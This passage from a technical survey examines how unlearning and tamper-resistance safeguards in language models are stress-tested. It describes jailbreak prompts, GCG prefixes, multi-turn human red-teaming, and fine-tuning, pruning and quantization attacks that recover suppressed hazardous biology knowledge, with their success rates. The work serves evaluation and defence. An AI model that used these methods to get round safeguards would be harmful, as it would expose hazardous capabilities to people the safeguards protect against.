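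The attacker's instructions for these questions sometimes include adding keywords unique to the correct option. Some prompts also changed the question. One asked whether a laboratory technique would work "definitively and without exception", although the original asked only whether it could be used. The probability of the right letter rose from 14% to 54%, but the rewording may simply have made that option look more sensible. A tester could check for this by running the same search with a wrong letter as the target. If the attacker could push the model to wrong letters just as often, its success with the right ones would not show that the model knew the answers.

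*REBEL* has no retrained control on either benchmark. One would be easy to make for TOFU, and it would show how many answers the same attacker could extract from a model that had never seen them. Without that comparison, we can't infer from the 60% for SimNPO how much knowledge remained. The results are better evidence that a model can pass a repeated-sampling test and still change its answers when someone varies the question.

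The unlearning methods also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SimNPO leaked more than NPO on TOFU but less on WMDP-Bio, even though the two methods scored similarly on the standard forgetting measures within each benchmark. The experiments used different base models, so a tester should not expect a ranking from one setting to hold in another.

### Two stress tests from August 2026

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tried to include a learned attacker, PAIR, by using it to write introductions to WMDP questions. PAIR sometimes stated the answer outright, which they fixed by having the judge check whether the model had only repeated a fact from the prompt. But PAIR also gave indirect clues, and they found no reliable way to remove those, so they left PAIR out of their final results.

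Diamant and colleagues kept three other attacks. One was enhanced GCG, a method Łucki and colleagues had developed to search for a prefix. DIA puts a fixed, invented conversation before the question. Crescendo leads up to the question over several turns, using lines from a prepared list that it can swap if the model refuses. They applied these attacks to five unlearning methods on two models. They also had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe biology questions close in subject to the hazardous ones, to see whether unlearning had damaged nearby knowledge.

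The results for Llama 3 8B on WMDP-Bio were:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best attack | Safe nearby questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | not tested | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

ELM trains a model to avoid words it associates with expertise in the subject. OrthoGrad changes the unlearning updates so that they interfere less with the retain set. RMU and SimNPO looked almost the same before the attacks, but the best attack recovered most of the accuracy that SimNPO had removed and very little of what RMU had removed.

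Diamant and colleagues' other results suggest that RMU damaged the model broadly, though they describe it as robustly erasing the knowledge. The RMU model did no better than chance on the safe nearby questions, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 60% to 40%. Nobody with biology expertise checked the safe questions, though the original model answered all of them correctly. If a model can no longer handle biology questions at all, an attack meant to recover hazardous knowledge will fail whether or not that knowledge is still there.

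The RMU version of Zephyr-7B was less damaged and provides a useful check on the attack. In the later run, enhanced GCG raised the model's score to only 36.4%, although Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9% with the same method on what appears to be the same public model. They had also restored the full score by removing directions from the activations. A tester who relied on the later run alone would have missed most of the remaining knowledge.

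Neither conversational attack worked on the Llama models. All ten scores fell between 24.7% and 25.9%, and some were lower than without an attack. But on Zephyr treated with ELM, Crescendo reached 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for enhanced GCG. Diamant and colleagues got a slightly higher score with a simpler method that required no search. They put ordinary school and college biology questions, with their answers, before each hazardous question, which raised the score from 26.6% to 55.8%. The added questions probably changed the context enough that ELM's suppression stopped working, since they are unlikely to have supplied the hazardous answers.

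Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, adapted REBEL's approach for a smaller test on TOFU. They tested a three-billion-parameter Llama model with 40 questions about two authors. Their attacker wrote eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical questions and plain requests for the answer, and reworked the prompts that failed. The attack success rate, averaged over the eight kinds, was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

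Lenient grading may partly explain why unlearning seemed to have achieved almost nothing in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Plain requests alone succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time there, whereas REBEL's direct questions succeeded less than 5% of the time for the same four methods. The two studies used different models and forget sets, and they also graded responses differently. Gupta and colleagues counted any response that a judge scored above 0.2 as a leak, while Rybak and colleagues' judge in the REBEL study rejected responses with scores of around 0.8.

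In a manual check of ten responses, a person agreed with the automatic decision on seven. Of the three errors, two were false alarms. One model, asked what an author's parents did, answered that they were an architect and a journalist. The right answer was a florist and a game developer, but the response scored 0.739. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten responses to cover different cases, so the check can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

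The judge's scores also correlated strongly with word overlap (r = 0.924) across 1,280 responses. This is weak support, because a wrong answer that repeats the author's name and the form of the sentence also overlaps heavily. A retrained control would have shown how often such answers count as leaks. Gupta and colleagues ran the standard forgetting test, which already compares each model with such a control, but they report no attacks on the control.

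They also translated the questions into seven languages, without adding any attack. Of 1,116 responses, 33 (3%) counted as leaks. This may be an undercount because the test used word overlap alone. A correct answer in Japanese or Arabic would share few words with an English reference answer, and the test found no leaks in either language.

### People against unlearned models

People can change their approach in ways that an automated attacker has not learned. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers a version of Llama 3 8B treated with RMU. The model had kept its general knowledge, so its low score on hazardous biology did not simply reflect broad damage. Li had also led the work on WMDP.

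The researchers turned 43 multiple-choice WMDP-Bio questions into open-ended ones, which largely removed the chance of succeeding by picking a letter. The red-teamers could chat with the model over several turns but not see its internals. They spent 240 hours, about five and a half per question. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with their default settings.

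The red-teamers recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 questions than all six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. They recovered about 17 more than the best single automated attack. Of their successes, 85.7% took more than one turn.

One red-teamer found that the model was vulnerable when they replaced existing terms with invented words. This fits what Łucki and colleagues found when they broke up the tokens that set off RMU's noise. In both cases, the model failed to recognise the topic but could still use its stored information about it. Fictional stories, which often work on models trained to refuse, were less useful here.

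Li and colleagues caution against directly comparing people with algorithms here. The red-teamers could choose which questions to work on, had no time limit per question and could try three temperatures. The automated attacks had only one turn, although two of them could use gradients. The red-teamers mostly lacked technical knowledge of biosecurity, which made them less likely to supply the answers themselves. Experts might have recovered more.

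A model's resistance to automated attacks was also a poor guide to its resistance to people. Li and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained to refuse harmful requests. Human red-teamers got harmful answers to 51.7% of requests from a model protected by circuit breaking, and to 70.4% from a related commercial model called Cygnet. The order was reversed for automated attacks, which had a combined success rate of 8.3% on the first model and no reported successes on the second. Cygnet's developers ran its automated tests themselves, so the comparison is approximate.

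### Attacks adapted to the defence

Developers often test a defence with a fixed set of old attack prompts, or run a standard algorithm without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned attacks for each of 12 defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions, using gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red-teamers. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

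None of the 12 defences was an unlearning method, so the attack success rates don't measure how often an adapted attack would recover forgotten knowledge. But they show that the failure of a standard attack may be very weak evidence of robustness. A developer can train a model to resist a known list of attacks, much as Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to handle its earlier failures.

Over 500 people took part in the human tests. On a selected set of defences and tasks, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one of them succeeded, so a failed attempt by one skilled tester is much weaker evidence that a defence works than failure by a large group.

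Nasr and colleagues also recommend telling red-teamers how a defence works. For an unlearned model, this would mean disclosing the unlearning method and which layers it changed. Łucki and colleagues relied on that kind of information when they adapted GCG to RMU.

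## Changing the weights: fine-tuning, pruning and quantization

A tester with access to a model's weights can keep the original question and change the model, usually by fine-tuning it for a few steps. A red-teamer limited to prompts has to search for a question that the unchanged model will answer.

Unlike GCG, which can only swap whole tokens, fine-tuning can take steps small enough for the gradient to be reliable. In a model with eight billion weights, √d is about 89,000, so a small random change would typically have about 1/89,000 of the effect of an equally large change along the gradient.

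Changing the weights also affects the model's answers to every question at once, so fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can restore its performance on a whole subject. But the tester must check that the examples didn't teach the model the answers.

### Why a few steps undo unlearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied why relearning can undo unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the model's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to show that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along directions where the activations varied little.

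Their theory gives the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses in T steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and c is a constant. If cσₖ² is 0.5 for a dominant direction, ten steps reverse 99% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, ten steps reverse only 5%.

The formula treats the model as roughly linear near its starting point and assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set. Related text probably does, because these directions seem to represent general features such as topic and grammar. This would explain why Łucki and colleagues could recover hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning on ten harmless biology texts.

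### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues compared attacks on weights with attacks on prompts. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions of the model at evenly spaced points in each method's training. Adding one public model gave them 65 models.

Five of their attacks changed only the prompt. GCG and a similar method used gradients, BEAST and PAIR searched without them, and the fifth was a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The other six tampered with the model's internals:

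- Two added optimised changes to the embeddings or to the activations at one layer.
- One pruned the model, which means setting its least important weights to zero.
- One fine-tuned it on unrelated Wikipedia text.
- Two fine-tuned it on biology papers. One of these changed all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone.

Each attack had to work on every question with the same prompt or the same change to the model. This made it harder for an attack to succeed by pushing the model towards a particular answer.

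These are the WMDP-Bio results for the best version from each of several methods. The last column is a score out of ten for written answers to ordinary questions.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
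| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Under prompt attacks alone, circuit breaking appears to have removed the knowledge more thoroughly than RMU. Under tampering, RMU appears more thorough, and the model with circuit breaking regains nearly all of the original accuracy. A small gain under attack is weak evidence that the knowledge remained, though, because the best prompt raised even the original model's score by five points.

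TAR (tamper attack resistance) looks like the exception. It trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and the best of the six tampering attacks raised its score by only eight points. But the TAR model could barely write fluent answers. Poor fluency can't fully explain its resistance, since the GradDiff model wrote almost as badly and still recovered to 67%.

Fine-tuning also took little compute. Che and colleagues say their attacks took at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50. One attack, a single step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers, raised the scores of models from six of the eight methods by more than 25 percentage points. By comparison, their GCG attacks ran the model at least 5,120 times.

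### What weight changes reveal about untried prompts

Testing a model with altered weights can help even a developer who never releases the weights and so may care only about prompts, because it puts the model under harsher conditions than it will face in use. Prompts and weight changes both alter the model's activations. If a slight change to the weights brings an answer back, the knowledge is probably still there, and some untried prompt might elicit it too.

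In principle, the highest leak rate over all prompts and permitted weight changes is at least as high as the highest over prompts alone, because the weights can be left unchanged. A real fine-tuning run covers only some of these combinations, so experiments are needed to tell whether it exposes more than a prompt attack. In Che and colleagues' tests, the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

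The researchers also tried a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Those connected with the institute ran it, and the others did not know how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The attack did better on the other five, so fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate rather than an upper bound. The 65 models amount to fewer than 65 independent tests, since most are successive versions from the same eight training runs.

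Some of the weaker tampering attacks were better at predicting which models a prompt would break. The success of embedding changes, activation changes, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text all correlated with the success of prompts. The correlations were weaker for the institute's private attack, but pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning still had some predictive value. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from a prompt, the correlation was 0.83 if the four included tampering attacks and 0.77 if they didn't, which corresponds to explaining 69% of the variation instead of 59%.

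### Eleven attacks, but few independent tests

Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the gains from all 11 attacks on all 65 models, giving more weight to the models with better unlearning. Three components accounted for 89% of the variation, so three suitably chosen numbers about a model are enough to roughly reconstruct the gain from each of the 11 attacks.

The attacks therefore overlap a great deal. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a tester who has run one learns relatively little from the other four. The first component mainly separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from everything else. These two also differed considerably from each other, which is a reason to run both.

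The small number of components may partly reflect the limited variety of models. All 65 were made from one base model using eight unlearning methods, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. The results may also not carry over to other questions. Most tampering results from WMDP-Bio predicted little about results on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute once the researchers controlled for each model's ordinary WMDP-Bio score.

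### Quantization

People often change a model's weights for reasons that have nothing to do with recovering knowledge. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. With N bits, a simple version replaces a weight w by:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

The maximum is taken over a block of weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a block whose largest weight is 200. The step Δ is 25 with four bits and about 1.56 with eight. If unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 4, four-bit quantization rounds both values to 0, which erases the change. Eight-bit quantization rounds them to about 3.1 and 4.7, so the change remains.

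Unlearning tends to make small changes to the weights because large ones damage the model. In three common benchmarks, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, peaks at 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. They gave each model the start of a passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

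| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained control | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a retain-set loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain-set loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Four-bit rounding restored most of the memorised text in two of these models. The control stayed at about 14, so the two models could not have produced the text by guessing. The next model scored 17.9, only slightly above the control, which is much weaker evidence that the passages remained. Gradient ascent alone passed at every precision, but that model also scored zero on the retain set, so it had stopped working.

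Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods that tried to protect the retain set, models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. These averages seem to compare each model with the original at the same precision, without subtracting what a control can guess. On questions about news articles, the retrained control would count as keeping 52% at full precision and 66% at 4-bit. Some of the 83% is therefore guessing, but the Harry Potter passages show that much of it is retained knowledge.

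### Why untargeted changes can work

Quantization, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text resemble random tests because none of them uses information about the missing answers. Random noise in the weights should rarely restore those answers.

Quantization restores unlearned knowledge better than random noise does because the unlearned weights are close to the original ones, so rounding sends many of them to the same values as the originals. In the first unlearned model in the table, quantization also raised the score on the retain set from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5. It seems to have reversed both the forgetting and the damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep, which random noise would be unlikely to do.

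This explanation is not quite complete, because most weights can round to the same value as before even with 8 bits. Suppose an update is 1% of a 4-bit step and the weights are spread evenly. About 99% of them will then round to the same value with 4 bits, and about 84% with 8 bits, where the update is 16% of a step. The other 16% move a whole 8-bit step, and together those changes may approximate the original update. With 4 bits, fewer weights change and each changes by more, which may be too coarse to reproduce the update.

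Fine-tuning on unrelated text follows a gradient. According to Xiao and colleagues' theory, unlearning disturbs dominant directions that the model uses for many texts, so improving its predictions on ordinary text could repair them. O'Brien and colleagues saw this effect in models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning these models on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology quickly made the protection ineffective.

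Pruning is closer to random noise than fine-tuning is. Che and colleagues removed the 15% of weights that contributed least, judged by the size of each weight and its typical input. If that restores an ability, pruning probably disrupts the suppression before the ability itself, as fuzzing is meant to. Pruning needs no gradients and only 224 runs of the model, so this check takes little compute, but it recovers less than fine-tuning on biology.

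A developer can protect unlearning against quantization by making larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. After 4-bit rounding, the two models that had scored 75.6 and 66.0 scored 16.4 and 0. The side effects varied with the unlearning method. When the researchers added the larger updates to gradient ascent with a retain-set loss, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

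### Safeguards that failed when the attack changed

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two of these safeguards, using the models their developers had released.

The first, RepNoise, pushes a model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues used the same code, data and settings but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

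The second was TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced as the first method to withstand the paper's own demanding tests. Those tests used 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning, with up to 5,000 steps. In the paper's results for three of these attacks, two failed completely and the third partly restored the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times with different random seeds. In its best run, each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's level before unlearning.

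One failed run is very weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack succeeds in a third of runs, a single run will fail 67% of the time, and five runs will all fail 13% of the time. By the same calculation as for random prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is 95% after one failure and 45% after five straight failures.

Qi and colleagues also worked out how TAR had been stopping the attacks. The first few steps of fine-tuning produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model broke. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps instead of 30, then gradually lowered it, and the same attack succeeded consistently. TAR had made the start of training unstable, much as some image-classifier defences had made gradients misleading, but a more careful search could still recover the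 knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set also recovered most of it.

Recovering the capability from an earlier version of the TAR model didn't require fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in the standard format and took the most probable letter as its answer, but over 45% when they asked the same questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. The later version fixed this, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 4.8% on school maths problems, compared with 74.4% before TAR.

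According to a later abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attackers cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which attacks a safeguard is meant to withstand. They compare this to the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools.

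A safeguard built to resist fine-tuning may be weak against other attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked such safeguards with well-known methods that do not involve fine-tuning. Success rates on three sets of harmful requests rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Those models mostly still had the knowledge, so the figures don't apply to unlearning. A tester would still need to check prompts and weights separately.

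### Defences that anticipate relearning

One general approach is sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. Ordinary unlearning looks for weights θ with a low unlearning loss L. SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the worst change δ up to some length ρ:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

This builds a small worst-case search into training. It protects only against changes of about length ρ, and many steps of fine-tuning can move the weights further than that.

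Xiao and colleagues compared SAM with two methods based on the dominant directions. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) filters those directions out of each unlearning update. Their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The loss then rewards changes along the minor directions, which relearning should take much longer to reverse.

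In their test, they unlearned the whole forget set, then fine-tuned the model on 80% of it and tested the model on the other 20%, which shared as little information as possible with the 80%. For biology, they fine-tuned on about 345 short sentences for up to 100 passes and recorded the highest smoothed accuracy reached during training. Accuracy is the average probability the model assigned to the right answer.

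| Method | Biology, before relearning | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient ascent | 29.0% | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| Gradient ascent + SAM | 29.3% | 62.4% | 57.7% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9% | 31.4% | 28.5% |
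| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking makes the output of certain parts of the network perpendicular to their original output. SAM barely helped gradient ascent, but SAM combined with CIR gave the lowest cybersecurity score after relearning, lower than MCU's. These figures fit Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that SAM's benefits are inconsistent, but they don't show that MCU is always better. Most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking came from CIR.

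The differences between the best methods are also hard to interpret, because a fifth of the 144 biology questions is only about 29. Xiao and colleagues chose MCU's main setting partly for its low score after relearning, so the method could have been tuned to the test to some extent. The general result seems more reliable, because MCU usually reduced relearning in two other model families and preserved their general knowledge.

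Xiao and colleagues also adapted an attack to the defence by training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. This restored the gradient-ascent model to 64.7% on biology but the MCU model to only 28.0%. A real attacker with access to the original model wouldn't need to attack the unlearned one, so this attack is useful only as a stress test. On cybersecurity, it restored the MCU model to 28.7%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary relearning, so it isn't clearly the stronger search. They did not test MCU against prompt attacks or quantization.

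### Models that never saw the data

The most durable results come from models that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models served earlier as an approximate control for WMDP-Bio, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of hazardous-biology keywords, about 8% of the main training documents. A looser version used a second model to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on subjects outside biology.

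O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which undid circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is what we would expect if the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to release and the attack had to teach them the subject from the beginning.

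The attack budget was large compared with earlier tests, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many organisations could afford. The models were also fairly weak, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it had learned, or learn them faster during an attack.

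The fine-tuning results compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning it withstood | What recovered the capability |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Up to 10,000 harmful examples, in a fixed order | The same attack with the examples shuffled |
| TAR | Up to 5,000 steps in its developers' tests | 1,000 steps with other random seeds or a slower start |
| Circuit breaking | No substantial amount | At most 50 steps on biology papers, or longer training on Wikipedia text |
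| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 100 passes through about 345 sentences | Nothing yet, beyond a few points |
| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer |

The budgets aren't directly comparable, because a step can cover anything from eight short extracts to 64 long ones, and the learning rates differ. The models also started with different amounts of knowledge.

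Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix a problem that a developer discovers in a finished model. Filtered models can also still use answers supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues largely prevented this by adding circuit breaking, but fine-tuning removed that protection, and none of their models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the answers.

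## Does the attack find the knowledge or supply it?

An attack can supply knowledge as well as find it. The passages given to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models supplied it openly, but a tuned prompt or a few steps of fine-tuning can supply it less visibly. A tester who doesn't notice will report that a capability survived when it was gone. REBEL's attacker is an obvious case, since it could see the answer when it wrote its prompts. Feng and colleagues looked for the problem in two attacks where it is harder to see, fine-tuning on the retain set and enhanced GCG.

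### Fine-tuning on facts about other people

Feng and colleagues started with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, so its training data can't have included TOFU's invented authors. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per author, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had never been trained on their answers. The same rise in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

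They blame spurious correlations in the benchmark. GPT-4 wrote all the author biographies, so the right answers may share a style, and Phi-1.5 may also have adapted to the question format. How they split the questions could matter too. If they split them at random instead of by author, over 90% of the remaining questions would be about an author who also appears in the 500 training questions, and one fact about a person often helps predict another. Whatever the cause, 25% is too low a baseline for a model that has just been trained on similar questions.

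### How much a prefix can hold

Enhanced GCG leaves the weights alone, but its prefix can hold information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 100-token prefix can hold about 1,500. Feng and colleagues estimated how many bits it would take to encode the answers that Łucki and colleagues recovered from the RMU model:

1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

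It takes two bits to specify one of four answer letters, and accuracy under attack is roughly 0.55. The prefix is therefore just long enough to contain the answers.

This estimate is too high, because a guesser gets a quarter of the answers right for free. If all four letters are equally likely, the minimum number of bits needed to reach an accuracy a on n questions is:

n × [2 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/3)]

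For 1,273 questions and 55% accuracy, that comes to only about 370 bits. We can also turn the formula round and ask how well a model that knows nothing could score if it decoded the prefix perfectly:

| Prefix | Capacity | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 75 bits | 38% |
| 20 tokens | 300 bits | 52% |
| 100 tokens | 1,500 bits | 86% |

So the prefix has even more room to spare than Feng and colleagues suggest.

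### Capacity is not content

Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on six questions, so storing the answers to those questions could explain at most six of the roughly 300 extra right answers it produced. If the other answers are independent of everything the search used, the prefix contains no information about them, even if it is long enough to store them all.

This defence is incomplete because the search used more than six answers. Its loss also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which still knew the material. Some of that knowledge could in principle reach the prefix, though the comparison covered only a few texts. A cautious tester would keep the original model out of the attack.

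A prefix could also raise the score by supplying a general rule, which takes very few bits to specify. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and a prefix might simply make a model favour long answers. That alone could explain the NPO model's score of 46.0% under enhanced GCG, but not the RMU model's 53.9%.

Feng and colleagues ran another experiment to show that a prefix can inject knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on the overfitted model using seven of the questions. When they put this prefix in front of every question for the original Llama, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

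That gain is about 177 questions, and the search again used only seven. The original Llama scored 39.9%, well above guessing, so it also had something to elicit. The prefix may have helped it use what it knew, or exploit shortcuts in the test. The experiment lacked one control, a prefix optimised in the same way on the original Llama. If that prefix also reached about 54%, the memorised answers would have contributed nothing. The experiment shows that a prefix can add 14 points without any unlearning, so a score under attack means little without a control.

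### Choosing a letter and writing the answer

Under Enhanced GCG, the RMU model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took its most probable letter as the answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when they scored the letters, but much less of it when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially for the NPO model.

A higher letter score may therefore reflect something less than usable knowledge. But the written score could understate the knowledge left in the model, because a long answer gives RMU's noise more chances to disrupt the output than a single letter does. Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than recalling it. A score of 26.3% is close to guessing if the prompt lists the four options, but far above it if the prompt doesn't. To interpret that figure, a tester needs the original model's score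 and a control's score in the same format.

Format affects the attack as well as the scoring. Feng and colleagues took one model unlearned on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned on ordinary text, and fine-tuned each on each kind of data separately. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. An outside tester who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may therefore miss knowledge that the developer could easily recover.

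### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the attack can't supply the answers:

1. Divide the facts to be forgotten into two sets, T and V, so that knowing T is no help in guessing V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

If fine-tuning on T undoes a general habit of hiding facts, the facts in V should reappear too. If unlearning removed the facts in V, fine-tuning on T can't bring them back.

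They define removal using a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, removal means I(U(θ); Y) = 0. The mutual information I measures how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer. If it is zero, the weights would look the same whichever year was correct.

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. To remove the facts, they used RMU, gradient ascent with a retain-set loss, and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the attacked models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. Comparing with a fine-tuned original cancels out any benefit from practising the format, but both accuracies still include correct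 guesses. If the original scored 70% and the unlearned model 62% after fine-tuning, the ratio would be 89%, but the unlearned model would have only 82% of the original's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

Truly independent facts are hard to find. WMDP contains near-duplicate questions, and Deeb and Roger's filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. They made a similar mistake in an early version of a dataset that paired invented people with random birth years. A few names appeared twice with different years, and the attack seemed to recover the forgotten information. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack could no longer recover most of the information after two of the three unlearning methods.

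The design can also miss knowledge. If each fact is hidden in a different place in the model, training on T might not recover V. The design doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

### Subtracting what a control gains

Deeb and Roger also built a model that was certain to retain the birthdays after unlearning. They trained the first half of its layers until the model got 98% of the birthdays right, then froze those layers and unlearned with the second half only, so the birthdays must still have been in the first half. The model scored 35% after unlearning and 83% after the attack. A control model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the attack.

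If the control started at 25%, the calculation is:

- Gain of the unlearned model: 83 − 35 = 48 points
- Gain of the control: 31.2 − 25 = 6.2 points
- Excess gain: 48 − 6.2 = 41.8 points

The excess gain leaves out the ten points by which the unlearned model beat guessing before the attack. Comparing the scores after the attack, which differ by 83 − 31.2 = 51.8 points, gives a better estimate of how much knowledge remained. The original score of 98% was 66.8 points above the control, so at least 78% of the knowledge remained. With 157 questions, the standard error of the difference is only about five points. The control's small gain may be luck, since it is the best result from several learning rates and training lengths.

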